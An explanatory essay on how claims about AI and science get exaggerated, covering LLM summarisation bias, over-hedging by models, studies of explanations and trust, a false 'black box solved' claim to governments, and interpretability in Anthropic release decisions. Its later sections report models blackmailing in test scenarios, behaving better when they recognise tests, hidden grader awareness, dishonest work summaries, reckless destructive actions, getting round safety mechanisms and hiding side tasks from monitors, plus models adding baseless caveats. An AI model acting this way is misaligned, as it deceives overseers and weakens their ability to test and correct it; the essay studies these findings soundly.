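Many people now get scientific findings from chatbot summaries. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. The study counted a conclusion as general if it left out how many people it applied to, put a past result in the present tense or recommended an action. In one trial, two specific doses of a diabetes drug controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug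 as an effective and safe treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes.

Over all the abstracts, the odds of a general conclusion were twice as high in the AI summaries as in the originals. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a general conclusion, while 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries of them did. Summaries by the three Claude models, however, did not differ significantly from the originals. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a general conclusion overall.

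Three of the systems, versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, also summarised the 100 full articles, which experts had already summarised in a digest for doctors. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (95 per cent interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts were careful writers addressing other experts, and a university press office might have generalised more than they did. Even a slight change, such as from "did not increase" to "does not increase", counted as broadening a claim, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were false.

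Two accounts of this study lost such details. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item from Peters' own university, Utrecht, reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 per cent of cases. That figure came from one model with one prompt, and it measured conclusions that were broader than the original. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. But the comparison with experts involved only 600 AI summaries, none of them by Llama. The phrase "five times more likely" comes from the paper's abstract, where Peters and Chin-Yee describe their odds ratio as "nearly five times more likely", a fair description only when the event is rare.

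Newer models have the problem too, though it is less one-sided. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings as if reporting each in The New York Times. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each rewrite with its original and judged which sounded more certain. The last column of this table is the first minus the second.

| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
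|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The Claude and Gemini models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, and the full-size GPT-5.4 did the reverse. Claude's poor result here does not contradict its good result in the 2025 study, which tested older versions on a different task and measured how broad a claim was rather than how certain it sounded. The same automatic judge found a change in 23.9 per cent of human-written news texts about these findings, but the comparison is rough because those writers had different information and aims.

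People agree only weakly about which of two sentences is more certain, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 in this study. GPT-5.4 mini's judgements matched the consensus better than the average person's did, but that is a low standard when people agree so little.

Belem and colleagues also told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent, averaged over five models. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common.

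When Belem and colleagues had AI models paraphrase their own output five times, most of the change in how certain scientific sentences sounded came with the first paraphrase. Sentences from X-ray reports, which contain many more words like "may" and "possibly", kept changing in later paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of these sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five.

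How a model interprets a finding also depends on which part of the paper it reads, and it may have access only to the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that one language model usually interpreted the main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion, though the test covered only a few journals from one publisher. However, in the small exploratory study *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (2026), AI summaries had about as many errors as human ones and more often assessed the quality of the research.

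### Caveats that AI models add

Some recent models do the opposite and add caveats that have no basis. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT existed, so that each paragraph would hold up under peer review. They counted qualifications that had no basis in the material the model was given, such as a warning that the results "do not by themselves establish" something. In paragraphs analysing results, the human-written originals had 0.04 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.47 in GPT-5.5's revisions and 1.30 in GPT-6-astra's. GPT-6-astra also retracted 7.9 per cent of the original claims and softened another 38 per cent.

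When Liao and colleagues asked the models only to polish the text, none of them added caveats like these. Asking for scientific accuracy brought most of the caveats back, even without any mention of reviewers. Two PhD students checked a selection of GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers. The retractions mostly corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. People in a small test found the revised text harder to read, while AI reviewers gave it higher scores.

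Caveats help readers when they appear where the evidence is weak. If a model scatters them through every paragraph, readers will struggle to spot the ones that matter, and the next person to summarise the text has good reason to cut them all. Revising a paper is a different task from summarising one, so these results don't contradict the earlier ones. Across the experiments, the certainty of an AI-written text depended heavily on the model and the request. Someone who reads only the AI version cannot tell how certain the original authors were.

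### How far readers stretch a claim

Readers can also draw broader conclusions than an unaltered text supports. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied generics, which are present-tense sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" that leave open whether they apply to some, most or all cases. They showed 432 people 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, in generic, past-tense or hedged form, and asked them to rate on five-point scales how widely each applied and how credible it was.

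People with at most an undergraduate degree rated the generic versions as more widely applicable than psychologists did, by 0.32 points, and as more credible, by 0.22. The differences from biomedical researchers were also modest, at 0.48 and 0.24 points. Scientists from other fields did not differ significantly from the lay readers, although there were too few of them to be sure. An official with a doctorate in economics might therefore read a claim about language models much as the general public does.

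The team put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, 50 times each. Both rated the generic claims as broader and more credible than lay readers did, and ChatGPT-5's credibility ratings were 1.05 points higher. When asked how best to report a result, ChatGPT-5 chose the generic form about half the time, compared with only 6 per cent of the people.

Interpretability papers often have titles that generalize about language models without stating limits, such as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers probably expected colleagues to supply the missing limits. Results from Peters and colleagues, who did not test any claims about AI, suggest that outsiders will supply fewer of them.

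Overstated reports can mislead even readers who know the field. Medical researchers call it "spin" when a report makes a disappointing trial sound successful. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites a study that found spin in about 60 per cent of a sample of abstracts from trials whose main result was not statistically significant. It also cites an experiment on cancer trials in which spin made clinicians and medical researchers more likely to rate a treatment as beneficial.

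### Explanations and the errors people miss

Interpretability news gives readers an explanation along with the claim. Several experiments have tested whether people judge a system better when they can see how it works, using systems much simpler than language models.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a prediction formula. Everyone got the same predictions, but some people also saw the formula, which added \$350,000 for every bathroom. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment.

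People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had learned how it worked. They did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who had the eight-fact version as a black box. Everyone then saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula priced much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

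The same thing happened in three of the four experiments. In the other, people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers added a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms. They concluded that the visible numbers had probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

Transparency hardly changed how much people said they trusted the model in this study, though the study is sometimes taken to show that transparency makes people trust a model too much. In the first experiment, people's confidence in the visible two-fact formula was a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the eight-fact black box (Cohen's d = 0.23, or 0.23 standard deviations). In the second, almost identical experiment, d was 0.07 and the difference was not significant. People missed more errors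 while reporting little or no more trust in the model, so a survey about trust could have failed to detect the effect.

Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people an AI adviser for judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and for answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 per cent right and the AI got 84. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89 per cent, and those who also saw the words behind its answer highlighted got 88. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

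Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with chatbots in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the chatbot's answers, both correct and incorrect. Links to sources and inconsistencies within the explanation reduced reliance on incorrect answers.

These participants were mostly members of the public. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools that chart how much each input affects a model's prediction. The researchers had built six problems into the task. For instance, they had changed the ages of some high earners to 38, so the model predicted high incomes at exactly that age. The data scientists found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at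 5.6 out of 7. One noticed the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model, so they weren't accepting just any chart. But few explicitly said they were suspicious, and they rated the model no less ready to deploy. Only 18.3 per cent of all respondents gave its readiness a low rating.

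Neither part of the study included a group that worked without the tools, so the study shows that data scientists can be confident and still miss a lot, but not that the tools caused this. The first part had only 11 participants, and their reported trust in the tools barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.9. The safest conclusion from all four studies is that an explanation can leave people no better at spotting errors, and sometimes worse.

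### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues paired familiar findings, such as people's tendency to assume that others know what they know, with either a good explanation or a circular one. Some versions also mentioned that brain scans had shown activity in a relevant area, which added nothing to the logic. The brain sentence made explanations, especially circular ones, more satisfying to non-experts and students in a neuroscience class, but not to neuroscience experts.

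Other researchers later found the same effect of irrelevant neuroscience text, but the evidence for a similar effect of brain images is much weaker. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that people rated the reasoning in a science article more highly when it came with a picture of a brain. Michael, Newman and colleagues then ran ten experiments with almost 2,000 people and found that the picture had little or no influence (*On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*, 2013). This is a reason to doubt that a colourful circuit diagram will persuade readers by itself.

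The most relevant result for interpretability is probably from Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), who found that people also preferred explanations in other sciences when these included irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. A report that a "panic" feature was active while a model invented a bug similarly explains behaviour in terms of smaller parts. The feature may be relevant, unlike the sentence about brain scans. But a reader could find the explanation just as satisfying if the feature had no effect on the behaviour, as was true of most of the "desperation" features that Anthropic tested in Claude Haiku 4.5.

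### How one clear example becomes general understanding

The loss of caveats and the persuasiveness of explanations can reinforce each other. Suppose a retelling of the Claude 3.5 Haiku study keeps the example about Dallas and Austin but leaves out that the method worked on only about a quarter of prompts. A reader can follow the example from start to finish, and may reasonably feel that researchers understand how the model answers questions.

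The example is much weaker evidence for this than it feels. Compare a method that works on 25 per cent of prompts with one that works on 95 per cent. If someone picked a single prompt at random and the method explained it, that success would favour the better method by

$$\frac{0.95}{0.25} = 3.8$$

But researchers choose which example to publish. If they try 20 prompts and present the clearest result, the chance of having at least one success to show is nearly the same either way, assuming that the prompts succeed or fail independently:

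$$\frac{1 - 0.05^{20}}{1 - 0.75^{20}} \approx 1.003$$

Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about how often the method works from the published example, however vivid it is. They need the success rate for that, but a number in a paper's limitations section is easy to leave out of a headline.

This account fits the J-space coverage, but it is a hypothesis assembled from separate experiments. Nobody seems to have studied both steps in the same group of readers.

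### What nobody has tested

There appears to be no published count of exaggeration in news about AI research comparable to the one for British health news. The experiments with AI summarisers used mostly medical and general science papers, and the one that used computer science papers was about revision. In the experiments on explanations, people judged individual predictions, whereas someone reading about interpretability forms an opinion of a whole technology or the company behind it.

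The largest gap in the evidence is that no study seems to have measured whether headlines about interpretability make the public, or the officials who write rules for AI, more likely to think that AI is safe. The headlines might have the opposite effect, since someone who reads that Claude has hidden thoughts, or that it attempted blackmail after researchers changed its internal patterns, could easily come away more worried.

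Researchers could run a basic experiment fairly cheaply. They would randomly assign people to read an accurate account of a finding, an overstated one or an unrelated article, then ask how likely the company would be to catch a dangerous fault before releasing a model. Officials are harder to recruit, and their answers might differ from the public's because they have advisers and hear from lobbyists. A better question for officials would be whether they would still require an independent test.

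## Claims to governments that AI is no longer a black box

Officials also hear about interpretability directly from companies and investors who want something from them. The clearest false claim came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In a November 2023 open letter to President Biden, the firm wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black box problem. It later repeated this wording to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, and one of its partners told the US Senate much the same thing. Nobody had solved the problem, and two people who had put their names to the claim later admitted that it was false.

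### What the sentence was for

Biden signed an executive order on AI a few days before the letter. In *Open Source AI*, a blog post supporting the letter, the engineer McNamara (2023) says the letter was meant to warn that the order's broad definitions could restrict open-source AI. In this debate, "open source" usually means that a developer publishes a model's weights, so anyone can run, study and change the model.

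The *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) sets out the argument around the sentence most clearly. Casado, a general partner at the firm, gave it to a Senate forum on 6 December. He listed three harms that would follow from restricting open-source AI, the first of which was a loss of safety. He argued that when code is public, thousands or even millions of people check every line for flaws, which makes heavy regulation unnecessary. He acknowledged that people who want safety rules often point out that nobody can explain how AI models reach their conclusions, but said that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", which he said ensured the integrity of open-source models. The claim is the same as the letter's, with slightly different wording.

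Casado needed that claim because his argument treats a model like ordinary software. Someone can read a line of a web browser's source code and work out what it does. A model's weights are just numbers, and people can't spot a flaw by looking at them, however many volunteers try. The comparison works only if people can read those numbers, so his whole safety argument depended on the false claim. Even if the claim had been true, the conclusion would not have followed, because being able to read a model doesn't mean that anyone has read it and found nothing wrong.

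Neither the letter's sentence nor Casado's specifies which advances had solved the problem. Casado had opened his statement by complaining that people who warn of AI catastrophe often offer "minimal or no data".

He could have made a better argument for open models. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in 13 of them, and Nanda could check Anthropic's J-space findings because another company had published Qwen's weights. Andreessen Horowitz also signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a 2026 letter about open models. In a passage quoted by the blogger Willison, the signatories argue that open weights let many researchers "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards", which is true even of models nobody fully understands.

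### Who signed it and who took it back

Signatories of the letter to Biden included Yann LeCun (then Meta's chief AI scientist), the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The fullest account of what happened next is *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Its writers campaign against building superhuman AI, so they have reasons to stress how little anyone understands AI, but they quote the people involved.

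Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter. The statement was "clearly incorrect", he said, "but I don't care much about that issue". When pressed, Casado acknowledged that it wasn't true. As far as the website's writers know, neither the firm nor any signatory has told either government about the error. *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article about the firm's campaign against a Californian AI bill, adds that Casado still had the letter pinned on social media months after his admission.

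That article calls the claim a lie. The admissions show that it was false, but not what its drafters believed when they wrote it, and Carmack's explanation points to carelessness. Officials may still have given the letter extra weight because of who signed it. LeCun is one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and a reader could reasonably have assumed that he had checked the claim before signing, but at least one other signatory had not.

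The firm's reuse of text also helped the claim to spread, because an error in a reused passage reaches every government that receives it. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to the Lords, shares whole paragraphs about China with Casado's Senate statement. The Senate version expresses concern about America's place as a "technological beacon", and the Lords version about the UK's.

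According to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, the other participants included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Madry of OpenAI. Any of them could have told a senator's staff that the problem was still open.

But the senators also heard about other kinds of AI, which could easily have confused them. WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023) reports on another forum in the series, where Capps, of the AI company Howso, wrote that transparent, trustworthy AI "is available today". He meant systems like his company's, in which people can trace a decision back to its causes. The claim may well be true of those systems, but it has no bearing on large language models. An official who put the two statements together might have concluded that the industry agreed.

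A few months later, the French Senate heard a stronger claim, about control as well as understanding. *AI #69*, a June 2024 newsletter by Zvi, quotes Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, as telling senators that the people who write AI programs are always in control of "all the outputs". Developers choose the training data and can block some outputs before a user sees them, but they don't control every output, as successful jailbreaks show.

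### Whether researchers share the blame

In May 2024 Anthropic published its study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The same day Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, praised the experiments but criticised how the company presented them. He had listed beforehand ten things the paper might do, and judged that it had done three. He thought it offered well-chosen examples without showing that sparse autoencoders could compete with other methods on practical tasks. He objected to broad statements in the paper, such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and to the publicity around each new result. He thought this kind of presentation had consequences outside the field, and that it seemed to have led to a policy memo that treated interpretability as solved.

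One reader who agreed with most of the post thought this last charge was unfair. The reader replied that Anthropic's researchers had clearly said the problem was far from solved, and that their paper discussed doubts about whether its methods captured what mattered. Chris Olah, who leads the work, had just told The New York Times that many challenges remained, although the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. The reader conceded that Anthropic probably overstated how useful interpretability was, but said it had not claimed to have solved the problem, and blamed Andreessen Horowitz for the error. Another reader agreed and accused the firm of lying to governments.

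Casper accepted that these points were basically fair and that Olah's team had stated the remaining work well. But he still wanted to know where officials and the public get the idea that the problem is solved, or soon will be, and he expected that sentences like the one about SAEs contribute to it. He thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, so that their words are harder for people with an agenda to misuse. He admitted that this would be a nuisance and might not be worth it.

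The dates weaken both sides of this exchange. The Claude 3 Sonnet study came out six months after the letter to Biden, so neither the paper nor its publicity can have caused the claim. Nor do the caveats in the paper and in Olah's interview show what the firm could have read in 2023. If Anthropic's work played any part, the most likely source is its October 2023 study, which found interpretable features in a single-layer model. Calling the problem "resolved" on the basis of that result would have been a huge exaggeration. The letter's sentence mentions no particular research, so nobody can check whether its drafters had read any.

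Casper's link between Anthropic and the letter is therefore a guess. His advice is sound either way, because other readers do start from the papers, where Joshi and colleagues later found many overstated claims. Olah's remark shows that such advice is hard to follow in an interview. The reader cited the remark as evidence of caution, but a busy official might remember only that the scariest obstacle was gone. Still, careful wording helps only if someone reads it, and most of the responsibility lies with the firm that made the claim and the people who signed it without checking.

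### What governments have written since

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directly contradicts the letter. It says the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood", and that experts know how language models work at a high level but often cannot say why a model produced a specific output. It warns that this makes such systems hard to use where lives are at stake, and recommends a research programme on interpretability. It does not adopt proposals to make interpretability a condition of deployment.

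The same plan encourages developers to release open models. The administration evidently didn't think it had to declare the black box problem solved to support open source, which makes the 2023 sentence look unnecessary as well as false.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than a hundred experts wrote with Bengio as chair, also says that models' inner workings are poorly understood. It lists this among the technical obstacles to managing AI's risks, and separately discusses the incentives that lead developers to withhold important information.

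Researchers had not become more confident in the meantime. In an 80,000 Hours interview quoted in the forum post *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said the hope of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He doubted the field would ever give the robust guarantees some people want from it, though he said it had already achieved useful things. Cammarata's more hopeful essay about neurons appeared only after both government documents.

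### When the black box becomes an excuse

Some critics think companies make the opposite mistake and exaggerate how mysterious their models are. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, argues that talk of black boxes makes AI products seem awe-inspiring and creates a "useful confusion" about what anyone can know. He accepts that the connections inside a neural network are hard to explain, and that Amodei described this accurately. But he objects that people then treat everything about the product as equally unknowable, including the company's deliberate decisions.

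Salvaggio's best example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had promised an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. According to Salvaggio, Grok differed from other models because of a line in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user types. The line told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. If the company publishes that instruction, people can see why the chatbot is contrarian without using an SAE.

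This matters most to people subject to an AI system's decisions. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told the Senate that people want explanations so that they can tell when a system has made an error and appeal if they have been wronged. A lender can give someone refused a loan much of what they need for this without tracing the model's circuits, by disclosing the data it used, the rule it applied to the system's score and the system's known error rates.

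Salvaggio is less convincing when he explains how models behave. He finds it unsurprising that Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in 84 per cent of runs of one test, because the prompt set up the drama and the model produces text to match. But in a similar scenario in the J-space paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail until the researchers intervened. Salvaggio's explanation fits both results equally well, so no one could have used it to predict which would occur. He also gives no case of a company refusing to disclose something on the grounds that its model was a black box. His essay supports the distinction between secrecy and ignorance better than it supports any charge about motives.

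Campaigners can also exaggerate how opaque AI is, and it is wrong to tell an official that nobody can explain anything a model does. If Anyone Builds It puts current understanding of AI at less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had of their chess computer, though it acknowledges that this is "not a calculated figure". But it also describes, with admiration, a demonstration involving a small Llama model that had answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce found that patterns associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates and with Bible verses were unusually active in the model. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

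When a company calls its model a black box, an official could ask which of the following questions it means:

| Question | Does the developer know? | What would help an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| What do the hidden instructions tell the model? | Yes | Publication |
| What data did the company train it on, and how did it choose them? | Largely | A summary, or access for an auditor |
| What went wrong in tests before release? | Yes, for the tests it ran | A fuller system card |
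| How often does an interpretability method work on this model? | Only if someone has measured it | Measuring the rate and publishing it |
| Why did the model give this answer? | Sometimes, and in part | Better methods |
| Does it have a fault that no test has revealed? | No | Better methods and more testing |

The developer could answer the first three questions now by disclosing what it knows. It could also find the answer to the fourth, which is easy to overlook because the developer can truthfully reply that it doesn't know. Nobody yet knows the answers to the last two, so a disclosure rule can't supply them. Publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself answer any of the six. It lets outsiders investigate the last three, but the developer can still withhold the training data or a full account of its tests.

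Some American states now require part of this information by law. *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, mentions transparency reports, training data summaries, incident reports and submissions to regulators about catastrophic risk. Cooley warns that companies may face legal claims if these records differ from what they tell investors and customers. If a developer advertises how well it understands its model but tells a regulator that nobody can explain the model's behaviour, a court could compare the two statements.

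## Interpretability evidence in decisions to release a model

The people at an AI company who decide whether to release a model can check a claim that AI is no longer a black box more easily than a senator can, because they work with the researchers who ran the experiments. Developers explain these decisions in system cards and, more recently, in separate risk reports. Anthropic once considered giving interpretability a much larger role, but in these documents it mostly uses interpretability to check other evidence, especially good test results that a model may have achieved partly by recognising the test.

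### A safety case built on looking inside

An early version of Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, stated that the fourth safety level (ASL-4) might require kinds of assurance that nobody yet knew how to provide, such as using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to do certain catastrophic things. In a 2024 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Roger Grosse sketched three safety arguments that a developer might make for an ASL-4 model. They were hypothetical examples, not company policy, and one relied on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or similar techniques to find worrying patterns of thought.

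The danger he had in mind was sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the tests or monitoring meant to catch it. Ordinary tests are weak evidence against this, because a model bent on sabotage would try to pass them. Looking inside might get around the problem. But a developer can only argue from "we saw no sign of sabotage" to "there was no sabotage" if sabotage always produces a sign:

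$$\text{sabotage on input } x \;\Rightarrow\; z_i(x) > \tau \ \text{ for some } i \in F$$

Here $F$ is the set of features that researchers watch, $z_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $\tau$ is the level that sets off an alarm. Researchers can test this on model organisms, whose faults they planted themselves. Extending it to a fault that arose by accident takes several assumptions, and later research gives reasons to doubt each of them:

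- **Sabotage involves a recognisable thought.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on writing good Spanish after researchers had swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space, so a well-practised behaviour can bypass the patterns they read.
- **The SAE has a feature for that thought.** On artificial data with some common and many rare features, all the SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed most of the true ones. Features for sabotage would presumably be rare.
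- **Researchers have labelled the feature correctly.** Several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5 looked alike, but only one of those tested made the model blackmail someone.
- **The inputs they checked resemble real use.** A model may have a reason to sabotage something only in a situation that no tester thought of.

Grosse acknowledged that none of his three sketches fully dealt with the risk. The interpretability sketch is still a useful standard of comparison because its argument depends entirely on evidence from inside the model.

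Anthropic published its first attempt at a complete safety case, a pilot exercise, in October 2025. It wrote in the introduction that it had previously published only sketches and knew of no such document from any other frontier developer. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how the team spent six months gathering information from hundreds of people and writing a 60-page report on Claude Opus 4, organised around nine ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman said that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The simplest safety argument, that a model is too weak to do much harm, was therefore no longer enough, and the case had to rely more on evidence about how the model tends to behave and on the safeguards around it.

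### Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Evidence about how a model tends to behave comes mostly from tests, but in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its tests as tests and tended to behave unusually well when it did. Before release, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal patterns associated with this recognition, suppressed them with steering and measured the model's behaviour again. Misbehaviour increased in some of these experiments, but even in the one with the largest effect, the model misbehaved less often than comparable earlier models had. Anthropic used this result to argue that the improvement over those models was real.

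This is a reasonable argument about progress, but beating an older model is a lower standard than being safe. The suppression may also have been incomplete, so that the model still partly recognised the tests and behaved better because of it. Or it may have damaged something else, such as the model's general judgement, and made the model behave worse than it would in real use. The later J-lens blackmail experiment on the same model has the same ambiguity.

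The experiment deserved a place in the decision to release Sonnet 4.5 because it gave a rough idea of how much the good scores depended on the model detecting that it was being tested. The scores themselves would have been available without any interpretability work.

Anthropic took a more drastic approach with Claude Haiku 4.5 that October, leaving the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios out of the system card. The model often remarked that the scenarios were tests and probably recognised them even when it didn't say so, so the company didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation of that kind. This decision rested mainly on what the model had written, but internal evidence matters more when a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

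### Mythos Preview and reasoning that shows nothing

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of part of the card, the researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They then used gradients to pick out the features that mattered most to a given output $y$. The usual calculation is

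$$\Delta y \approx z_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}$$

which estimates how much the output would change without feature $i$, from the feature's activity and the output's sensitivity to it. This is far quicker than removing thousands of features one at a time, but it can be badly wrong when the real effect is not proportional to the change. The summary calls the selected features "causally important". A gradient alone only suggests this, and researchers have to change the feature to confirm it.

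Some of the feature labels are alarming, such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, reports that features for rule violation, concealment and manipulation were regularly active while the model misbehaved, even when an auditor reading only its written reasoning would have found no hint of this.

To use such features as an alarm, the auditor would also need to know how often they are active during harmless work. A model may represent concealment simply because it is writing a crime story or reviewing code for security holes. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against relying on written reasoning than for relying on the features.

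Mythos Preview also went through a new 24-hour round of alignment testing before Anthropic's own staff could use it in agentic tools, which let a model take actions on a computer. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about 12 lines of assessment in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later. The round was short, and interpretability was only one part of it. Still, a developer that had based its decision on this round would have approved the model without knowing about those behaviours.

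The overall assessment was that the model had no coherent misaligned goals but that its risks were not negligible. Behavioural tests alone could have supported the first conclusion. The internal evidence mainly supported the second, because it showed the model representing its actions as violations while it carried them out.

### The cards for Fable 5 and its successors

Later in 2026 Anthropic began to release its strongest models in pairs. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity and is available only to approved users. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wants. The company writes that its interpretability analyses "indicate that [the model] is aware that these actions are transgressive".

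Features that researchers had labelled as related to wrongdoing were active at the time, but "aware" is a strong word for this. The finding is still useful to a developer. If the features had been inactive, the model might have failed to notice that it was breaking a rule, and better instructions might have solved the problem. Clearer rules are less likely to help if the features were active.

The same card has a figure for hidden awareness of grading, according to a guide by the agency Digital Applied (2026). In coding environments where a model had plenty of opportunity to cheat its grader, about 24 per cent of training episodes showed internal signs that the model thought it was being graded. The guide describes 6 per cent as actively exploitative. The model almost never wrote any of this down. The awareness changed how the model presented its work, for example by leading it to add hedges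 and phrases like "as you asked", but did not change the code.

This matters because the guide also reports a large improvement in honesty. When Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 6.0 per cent for Mythos 5 and 4.6 per cent for Fable 5. Writing an honest summary is a matter of presentation, which is what the hidden awareness affected. The grading figure comes from training and the honesty figure from a separate test, so the first may not explain the second. But the grading figure is a good reason to check whether the model would write equally honest summaries if it did not suspect a grader.

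Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", and that this ability has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. The evidence that these effects are modest comes only from the cases researchers tried.

Anthropic's September *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) devotes about four of its more than 200 pages to analyses of the model's internals. They appear in a part of the alignment chapter called "Reliability of this alignment assessment" and are meant to help readers judge how far to trust the other tests, which include an automated audit of the model's behaviour, a review of its training and monitoring of its use within the company. The monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety mechanisms in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, with no sign of a goal beyond finishing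 the user's task.

In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, not to anything seen inside a model. The company also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If that trend continues, written reasoning will become less useful to safety teams, and they will have a greater need for evidence from the activations.

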